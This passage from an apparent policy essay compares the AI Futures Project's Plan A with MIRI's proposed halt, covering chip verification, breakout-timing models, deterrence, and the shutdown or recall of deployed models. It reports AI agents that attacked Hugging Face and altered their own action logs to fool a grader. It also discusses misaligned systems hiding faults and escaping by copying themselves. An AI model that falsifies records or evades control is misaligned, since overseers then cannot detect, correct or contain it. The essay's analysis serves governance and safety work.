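The AI Futures Project expects this openness to reduce the incentive to race, as it did in Gan's model. For example, a company would gain little from a design that made its AI's reasoning unreadable to humans, because it would have to share any advantage with its competitors.

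Transparency also lets secret projects read the research. The supplement estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. That would fall to 47 percent if researchers worked inside a secure area and only inspectors' reports came out, and to 14 percent if the researchers couldn't leave either. These figures are very rough guesses. The AI Futures Project still prefers openness, because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects and thinks regulators will judge a safety case better if outside experts can criticize it.

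Plan A also limits deployment, according to what the AI is for.

| Risk | Use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | AI research and development | Runs only inside research data centres, under special controls |
| High | Building robots or chips, or research relevant to engineered pandemics | The data centre records everything the AI does |
| Lower | Most other work, such as chatbots, medicine and law | Less capable models may run without keeping any record |

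This resembles Stix and colleagues' advice to base restrictions on the deployment context. It also applies the strictest rules to a company's use of its own models for research, the area where most current laws are weakest.

In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop raising the limit once it reaches about the level of the best human experts. The safety case for systems at this level depends on keeping them in data centres they can't escape and having AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. It doesn't assume that they are aligned. Alexander accepts that these measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence. Researchers use the contained systems to work on alignment, and around 2040 they become certain enough of success to continue.

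In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if states adopt Plan A. He puts the chance that they adopt it or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. If "more likely than not" means 55 percent, adopting the plan would reduce the risk by 40 percentage points, so a 5 to 20 percent chance of adoption would reduce the expected risk by 2 to 8 points.

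### Where the two plans disagree

The main disagreement is whether more capable AI would help to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues think the first systems able to do alignment research might be neither aligned nor controllable, and call relying on them an irresponsible gamble. The AI Futures Project thinks the greater danger is that a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, would collapse. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's view that even a well-run halt could plausibly do so within about a decade and lead to another race.

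The AI Futures Project says people should prefer a halt if they expect the agreement to last and doubt that building stronger systems early would make anyone safer. It thinks the best halt would eventually lead to a planned restart.

One plan bans research on algorithms, while the other publishes it. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that open research would probably lead to an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make data-centre inspections useless. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to it if politicians were willing. Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress by having most improvement come from larger training runs. Another participant pointed out that keeping such an efficient algorithm secret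 would be a problem, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of it, each could run it without the other finding out.

They also differ on who should be in control. An older proposal, published in 2023 by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, went furthest in concentrating development. Its Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution allowed to build advanced AI, and member states would ban everyone else from doing so. In the many-developers formula, that reduces n to 1, but the outcome then depends on one institution's judgement. MIRI's draft starts with no developers and might end with one project of this kind. Plan A keeps many companies in several countries and aims to make each one safer.

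Neither plan sets an exact safety threshold. MIRI wants a consensus among experts, and Plan A calls for safety cases that survive public criticism. But Scher and colleagues call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. If Kokotajlo's 15 percent estimate is right, and most of it is a risk of extinction, Plan A fails that test. The halt might fail it too, depending on how likely it is to collapse and what would follow. Scher and colleagues give no figure for that.

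### Building an off switch first

States could prepare to stop AI development without yet agreeing to stop it. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI call this an *off switch* in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Governments would create the laws, institutions and technical means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and could decide later whether to use them. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark have called for a similar option to slow down or pause.

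According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips in Plan A's data centres would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop the chips from working at any time.

The attraction is that people can want the option without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Alexander expects the monitoring technology for Plan A's data centres to take one to two years to get ready. Suppose that preparing to halt takes two years, and that AI development has a hazard rate of 1 percent a month during that time. If governments wait for a frightening accident before they start preparing, the risk while they prepare is

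1 − exp(−0.24) ≈ 0.21

or 21 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that they will ever want to halt, building the switch now removes about 6 percentage points of risk, provided it works at once. All these numbers are invented, but they show why someone who thinks a halt will probably never be necessary might still pay for the switch.

An off switch has to stop the use of models as well as their training, because stopping training alone does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. It also works only if someone notices the danger in time. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. Having a switch might also encourage governments to continue AI development for longer than they otherwise would.

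If either state could use a shutdown switch alone, it might stop its rival's data centres during a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Requiring both states to agree would prevent that, but the state causing the danger could then refuse.

MIRI's draft comes with a plan to reach the full halt in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between states. Scher and colleagues say arms control has historically developed this way, and that governments can take the early steps before they are willing to take the later ones.

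### Objections to Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that Plan A specifies how states would monitor each other but not how they would settle disputes. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and Xi Jinping eventually agrees to a ban if America accepts one too. The paper objects that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way.

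Kokotajlo's colleagues had debated how much structure to include. In their reply, they invite critics to propose something better, and say that open research and states' ability to destroy each other's computing power would be better than the present situation, even without a formal procedure.

The objection seems right, and it affects Plan A more than MIRI's draft. If the two countries can't agree under MIRI's draft, the ban continues. Plan A has no such default, and it requires difficult decisions every year as new methods appear. It might help to keep each new method banned, and the capability limit where it is, until both countries approve a change. This would give each country a veto, but they could usually reverse a mistaken refusal.

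Other critics doubt that America and China would sign. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts America's lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident China may not think it needs an intrusive agreement to avoid falling behind. The reply is that this would weaken China's reasons to sign but strengthen America's.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman sees a more basic conflict between what the two governments would accept. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. The AI Futures Project argues that anyone worried about losing control of AI, or about a few people controlling it, should still prefer the deal, though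 it expects the leading American companies to oppose the deal strongly. This argument is about what would be good for Americans in general, so it doesn't answer Friedman's objection about what their government would accept.

Séb Krier, who has worked for the British government, objects to having a grand plan at all. He thinks societies should mostly deal with AI by trial and error, and that Plan A would let an elite decide which research to allow. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says its proposal has no central planner and leaves ten more years for trial and error. The group concedes that a story makes it hard to separate its writers' predictions from their recommendations, and that the group doesn't love one of its own proposals, a heavy tax on persuasion by AI.

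The argument about trial and error depends on whether failures are visible. Kokotajlo says in the interview that a misaligned system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to. In that case, ten more years would help only if researchers used them to find ways to detect hidden faults. If most faults are visible, Krier's approach works better, though there would still be little reason to rush it.

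Privacy is another concern, because inspectors would have physical access to most of the world's AI activity. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A reserves at most 100,000 of about 100 billion H100-equivalents for unrecorded uses. According to the reply, Plan A would still work if that share were much larger, and most of the alternatives would let governments see even more.

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the loudest objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should give anything up to slow it down. This objection is stronger against MIRI's draft than against Plan A. MIRI's ban on large training runs would immediately deprive people of new and better models. Plan A's limit, set at the level of the best human experts, would do little harm if AI never got near it, though companies would still have to pay for inspections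 and publish their research.

### What states have agreed so far

No state has accepted anything close to either plan.

| Step | Who is involved | Limits development or deployment? | Binding? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | No common limits | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
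| UN request, 23 November 2026 | Secretary-General António Guterres, addressing all countries | Not yet; asks for a framework within a year | No | Asks for independent oversight |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November 2026 | Britain, for the G20 | Not yet; would require human oversight | Undecided | Would include independent checks |

The dialogue between the United States and China matters most, because they have the leading developers. The two countries discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Officials discussed AI again in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington for a summit, after which the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by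 November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News reported that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Accounts differ on how much else they settled. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes only an agreement to discuss how they would notify each other about incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

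A working channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American company and copied itself to servers in China, the two governments would have to act together within hours. But the channel would not help prevent the escape, and each government would have to trust what the other told it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security also asks its signatories to share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limit on risk. A company that thought outside testing was inappropriate could sign it without changing what it does.

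Guterres wants countries to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't oblige them to do so.

In 2027, Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to agree on a Manchester Compact on AI. His office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has suggested that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so the compact may delay binding rules in Britain.

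### What Washington and Beijing say they want

At the September summit, Xi said that AI should stay under human control. According to China's official account, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Rivals can discuss misuse more easily than a limit on their strongest models, since neither wants terrorists to have a biological weapon.

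China's language became stronger in November. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. China's economic planning agency also promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Those standards could eventually bind Chinese developers, but China hasn't said it would accept foreign inspectors or a limit on training.

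The American position has changed several times. President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September. At the summit he said he would leave regulation of advanced AI unchanged and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, according to Mills. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave America far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

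Trump's condition about China is compatible with an agreement, because a limit on both countries need not leave either behind. His opposition to robust regulation is much harder to reconcile with an agreement, because he can't promise China that American companies will slow down if he won't impose strict rules on them. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

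The two governments could use the dialogue to prepare for an agreement before either leader wants one. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Neither task would require either government to promise to slow down.

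## How long could rival states keep such an agreement?

An agreement between the United States and China would last only as long as each could detect a *breakout* (a secret or sudden advance by the other) in time to respond before the advance became decisive.

### What inspectors would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors have to confirm both that a country uses its declared AI chips as it says and that it has no large collection of undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare their nuclear material, inspectors check it on site, and intelligence agencies volunteer tips about secret facilities. Visits to declared sites alone would not reveal those facilities.

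Inspectors can miscount chips even in a building they know about. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspection as highly effective but describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China and put dummy servers in their place, with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to test that the machines work, and they need a reliable list of which chips should be there.

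Inspectors can check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server in a known place send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that several servers can together narrow down the position, though indirect routes and congestion make the estimate less exact. Those delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a smuggler can't use them to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. The method doesn't work on chips stored without power.

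Confirming what a data centre has computed is harder. Suppose a company says its chips spent March answering customers' questions. Inspectors could record the data going in and out, rerun a random sample of the work on computers they trust, and compare the results. If they reran one step in a hundred, a company that had falsified 300 steps would have a 5 percent chance of escaping detection (0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors could also compare the electricity bill with the declared work, since a hidden training run would use extra power.

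| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Already in use for export controls |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | New, but possible within about a year |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any kind of cheating | Available now, with unknown reliability |
| Devices that record network traffic | What enters and leaves, and perhaps what the chips computed | Simple at the edge of a data centre, harder inside it |
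| Power meters and reruns | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs development |
| Security features built into chips | What each chip ran | Some are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |

Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to verification. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that recording traffic at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the centre itself cost. Rodriguez and Cox give 0.1 to 1 percent for all of Plan A's verification equipment at a new site. But many of the technical methods have not yet been built or tested, and they still need to withstand serious attempts to cheat them.

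Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on people. If each layer independently had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the three human layers together would catch 87.5 percent and all six would catch 98 percent. But the layers may not be independent in practice, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

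### Could a state hide enough chips?

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a small city. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says that the two countries would find most of the others through customer records from companies such as NVIDIA and the chipmaker TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure that new chips also went to inspected sites.

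Smuggled chips are the obvious gap in those records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. A fivefold range is a poor basis for a treaty, although Plan A would give inspectors much better access than Epoch AI had.

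*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centres. Satellite images can help, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents them as one of several methods.

Alexander describes the missing 1.5 percent as a share of China's chips. But a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's detailed estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the *world's* AI computing power if it started a year before the deal. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, 1.4 percent of the world's total would be 14 percent of China's.

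The AI Futures Project still expects a secret project to be slow. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post about Plan A, a defender of the plan says such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It also couldn't easily use the best legal AI systems for its research, because inspectors would monitor what those systems did. Alexander says it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The commenter gives it about a 10 percent chance of surpassing top human experts undetected before 2040.

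Some readers worry that a secret team might discover a much more efficient design, perhaps one closer to the human brain. The reply is that such jumps seem to be rare and people have long looked for brain-like designs without success. This is reasonable evidence about the past, but Plan A would give secret teams an unusually strong motive to look for such designs.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, puts the risk from a covert project higher, at about 20 percent, including cases where the project only gets far enough to force the other side to act. But the writer worries more that the deal will collapse, and cites a co-author's estimate of a 50 percent chance that it breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 6.7 percent a year, or 29 percent over a five-year pause. If collapse and covert projects were independent,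 the deal would have a 40 percent chance of avoiding both for ten years.

Alexander draws a similar lesson from nuclear agreements. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

### Why the response window shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier model of competing laboratories to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops completely, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

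Suppose both countries pause AI development but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to catch up. It needs 8.61 months if it starts one year into the pause and 5.74 months if it starts after two years. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

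A fixed standard for detection would therefore stop working during the pause. Inspectors who could find any breakout within ten months would be fast enough at the start, but too slow a year later.

Gan then asks when both countries would choose to cooperate. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2, a race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Each value combines the chance of survival, a share of control over the future, and costs. For mutual restraint, the calculation is

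(1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

where 0.1 is the risk of catastrophe, 1 is the value of surviving, 2 is the value of half the control, and 0.2 is the cost of pausing. Gan chose these numbers for illustration and has no evidence for them.

If monitoring produces findings at a rate of m a month, the chance of catching a breakout within a window of w months is 1 − exp(−mw). A country that gets caught ends up in a race, so cheating doesn't pay if

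3.2 × exp(−mw) + 1.0 × [1 − exp(−mw)] ≤ 2.5

which means that mw has to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the amount by which restraint beats racing, so m can't exceed 0.0556. The shortest window that allows cooperation is then

0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring (limit 1.5) |
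|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
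| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | Cooperation never starts |

Matched safety research makes restraint safer without making a breakout more attractive. Gan assumes this research cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of restraint to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for inspections.

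If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so how long cooperation can last depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead requires as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, cooperation can't start.

### Is that long enough for Plan A?

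Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts lasts five years. Gan's estimate that an agreement with cheaper monitoring would last 31.8 months assumes a 36-month pause. Near the end of that pause, a breakout wouldn't have time to succeed before both countries restarted anyway. With a five-year pause, the same equations show the agreement lasting about 36 months. To keep it going until near the end of the five years, when the response window would be little more than a month, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the original amount.

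This comparison is probably too pessimistic about Plan A. In Gan's model, the follower cheats with its entire national programme, which keeps growing. If inspectors controlled nearly all the chips, a secret project would have only the hidden ones. If it had a thirtieth of the follower's computing power, its own research would run at about 18 percent of the normal speed, because research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power. Under Gan's simplest formula, which ignores the growth of computing power, catching up would then take about 23 months instead of 12. If the hidden stock couldn't grow, the window also wouldn't shrink during the pause. Counting chips may therefore do more to extend the agreement than detecting breakouts faster.

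In the example, a breakout also counts as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. But in the same model, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be first to surpass top human scientists. The follower's temporary lead therefore matters only if the follower can do something decisive with it before the leader reaches that level.

In other ways the example is too optimistic. It requires only enough monitoring that a country should expect to lose by cheating. At the start, that means a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, so a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would require monitoring that costs each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

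Deterrence also requires a credible threat that the leader will restart development. When Gan uses the risks from the earlier laboratory model, this threat is less credible the more dangerous AI is. A race at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather let its rival advance than join a race, and the rival has no reason to fear detection. After about six months of safety research, the risk from a race falls enough to make the threat credible. Cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

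### What inspections give away

Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but leaves out the risk to the monitored country's security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue, in work that Gan cites, that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can create this risk. An inspector who confirms that a data centre contains the right chips may also learn where its power and cooling systems are.

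That information could be useful in a war. A 2025 report, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, warned that relatively cheap attacks could disable today's top AI data centres for months, and that spies could steal the models inside.

A small addition to Gan's example shows how much this might matter. Suppose that exposure to inspectors lowers each country's payoff by 0.3 whether or not it complies, which is a fifth of its gain from cooperating. Each country will then spend at most 1.2 on monitoring instead of 1.5. The shortest workable window rises to about 8.6 months, and cooperation ends around month 12 instead of month 18.9.

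Engineers may be able to reduce how many secrets monitoring exposes. Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices that analyse a country's data confidentially and reveal to the other side only whether that country is complying with the rules. They would also limit inspections to projects that use thousands of chips for months. But both countries would have to trust the devices, and each would suspect the other of hiding something in them.

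Plan A's open research has a similar drawback, because secret projects could use it too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one person's estimates of the tradeoff. Under total research transparency, secret projects could use about 38 percent of all AI progress, while about 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions would reach the wider world. If only inspectors' agreed reports were released, the figures would be 24 and 40 percent. Under near-total secrecy, secret projects could use only 7 percent of the progress, but almost none of the safety information would reach the wider world.

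### Threatening sabotage instead

States that can't trust each other might rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which each major power can sabotage a rival's attempt to build a destabilising AI system. If every state expects sabotage, none gains by trying to build such a system first. They compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

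Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of AI models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. The threat of sabotage works as a deterrent only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it, so states would still need verification. A state that can't tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one might attack a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one.

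Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence works only if leaders already believe in it. A president who thinks superintelligence is decades away won't expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will let states build dangerous systems with less equipment. They acknowledge that it could still provide time for safety research, and that a race without deterrence also risks war.

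An attack on a country's AI chips may not gain much time. Suppose it destroyed 90 percent of the chips but none of the factories that make them. If the stock had been doubling every six months and production stayed on that trend, the country would have more chips than before the attack within six months. Attacking the factories would cause a longer delay but also a much larger crisis.

Deterrence might even make AI systems more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states might want systems that strongly favour their own side and police their rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. But they note that states would probably build such systems anyway, so it is unclear how much deterrence would add to the danger.

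Plan A includes a more controlled version called *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither country could defend its chips abroad, so each would destroy them before leaving to prevent the other from seizing them. Both would then fall back on smaller stocks of chips agreed in advance.

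Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that governments probably wouldn't go through with destroying the data centres. Doing so would immediately harm citizens and companies, and it wouldn't help China win a later race, because America could first copy its models and algorithms elsewhere. The arrangement therefore depends on both governments still believing that a fast race would be unacceptably dangerous. A change of president or a loss of public support could end that belief, and these are also likely reasons for the deal to collapse.

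### Can the leader promise not to exploit its lead?

A state has the strongest reason to attack a rival's AI project if it expects the rival to use the resulting AI against it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Such a promise would be in America's interest because it might prevent a war.

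They see two reasons for an adversary to doubt America's promise. First, AI could make America so powerful that today's penalties for breaking a promise would no longer matter, so an aggressive government could keep its word only until it was strong enough to break it. Second, a sincere president may have an aggressive successor, or may become more aggressive once domination is possible.

A public pledge alone is weak because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to China, especially if they thought the country gained by it. Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and using hardware to prevent models from having certain capabilities. The strongest guarantees would make an attack extremely difficult or impossible rather than just deter it. Some of these guarantees depend on technology that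 doesn't exist yet.

The promise may not have to be completely convincing, because adversaries are uncertain about other things too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that America would get it first, and a 60 percent chance that America would then use it to destroy their state. The overall risk is

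0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15

or 15 percent. If they would go to war to avoid any risk above 10 percent, measures that halved the last figure would be enough to keep the peace, because the total would fall to 7.5 percent. But if they were certain that America was about to gain the advantage, the same measures would only reduce the risk from 60 to 30 percent. America therefore has a better chance of reassuring China before its lead looks decisive.

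Patell and Guest add that the promise might only have to last until the adversary caught up or found some other source of strength. If that took five years, there would be at least one American presidential election in that time, and China would still have to trust the winner.

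## Can a failure be contained after deployment?

Even if rival states keep an agreement, a system it allows may turn out to be misaligned after deployment. The harm then depends on how soon someone notices, how many copies are running and where, whether anyone can switch them all off, and how much essential work would stop with them. If people can still contain the harm, even if doing so causes heavy losses, Stix and colleagues call the loss of control bounded.

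### How soon does anyone notice?

Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

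People first believed that one or two agents had carried out the attack, but an investigation by METR found about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents had also altered records of their own actions, mainly to fool the software that graded their test. Investigators who relied on those records alone could have reached the wrong conclusion.

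Delay matters most if a system can spread. If the number of copies of an escaped system doubles every day, a developer that takes a week to notice will have 2⁷ = 128 times as many copies to find. If the number doubles once a week, there will be only twice as many. OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own tests, which made them much easier to stop than a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

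### Switching off a hosted model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually *host* their strongest models, which means customers send requests over the internet to computers the company owns or rents. The company can therefore cut off one customer or all of them, and this can happen quickly. In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government blocked access to it for people who weren't US citizens.

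O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, proposed a procedure for dealing with dangers that appear after release. Its four stages are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Shutting the model down is the most drastic correction. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists milder ones, such as restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature or forbidding a use. According to the same paper, a company also needs continuous monitoring and thresholds for when to act.

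A company with milder options than withdrawing a model has less reason to wait until it is certain something is wrong. But O'Brien and colleagues discuss what might discourage it from acting at all, including harm to the company and coordination problems. If it withdraws a model while competitors keep selling models with the same fault, it loses customers and much of the danger remains.

Dependence makes the decision harder. Suppose shutting a model down costs C, and letting it run has a probability p of causing a loss L that the shutdown would prevent. Shutting it down is worthwhile if

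p > C / L

If shutting down a model for a week costs $5 billion and could prevent a $100 billion loss, a 5 percent chance of that loss is enough to justify the shutdown. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the model and the cost rises to $50 billion, the chance must be 50 percent, and officials may not have that much evidence until it is too late to prevent the loss.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, therefore recommends preparing society for an emergency shutdown as well as for the AI. If food, medicine and electricity supplies could survive a shutdown, officials would be more willing to order one. Such preparation lowers C in the formula, and Gruetzemacher considers it politically easier than slowing AI development. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for resilience, because damaging AI incidents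 may become a persistent feature of life.

### Nobody can recall released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. If a fault turns up, the developer can take the file off its website and publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies people already have or make anyone update them. A government's legal power to recall a model has the same limit.

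Publishing the weights also makes faults harder to notice. Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that people can use and modify open-source models with little oversight. A developer that hosts its model can search its records for other cases of a newly discovered fault, but it has no such records when other people run the published weights.

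| How the model runs | Who can stop it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| On its developer's computers | The developer | Harm it has already set in motion |
| At several cloud companies | Each company | Copies at any company that refuses |
| From published weights | Everyone who runs a copy | An unknown number of private copies |
| From weights that a thief or the system itself copied out | Whoever controls the computers, if anyone can find them | Hidden copies |

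Large models need expensive chips, so governments could ask companies with big data centres not to run a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues describe computing power as a complementary point of oversight. Such requests might stop most large-scale use, but they would become less effective as better chips and algorithms let more people run the model at home.

A developer could also host a model for a while before publishing it. If a fault takes six months on average to come to light, at a constant rate, then waiting a year would reveal it with probability

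1 − exp(−2) ≈ 0.86

or 86 percent. But the wait wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only after somebody modifies the model, or one that the model hides.

Open weights have advantages in an emergency. Independent researchers can study the model closely, and a hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it after the developer shuts down its servers. But for models that could cause a catastrophe, it's hard to see how these advantages could justify giving up any chance of recall.

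An alternative is to protect the things an AI might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that defences that worked against a superintelligence would also protect people from open models, whereas containing a system at its source doesn't. Defences that strong would be difficult to build.

### Plans for an emergency

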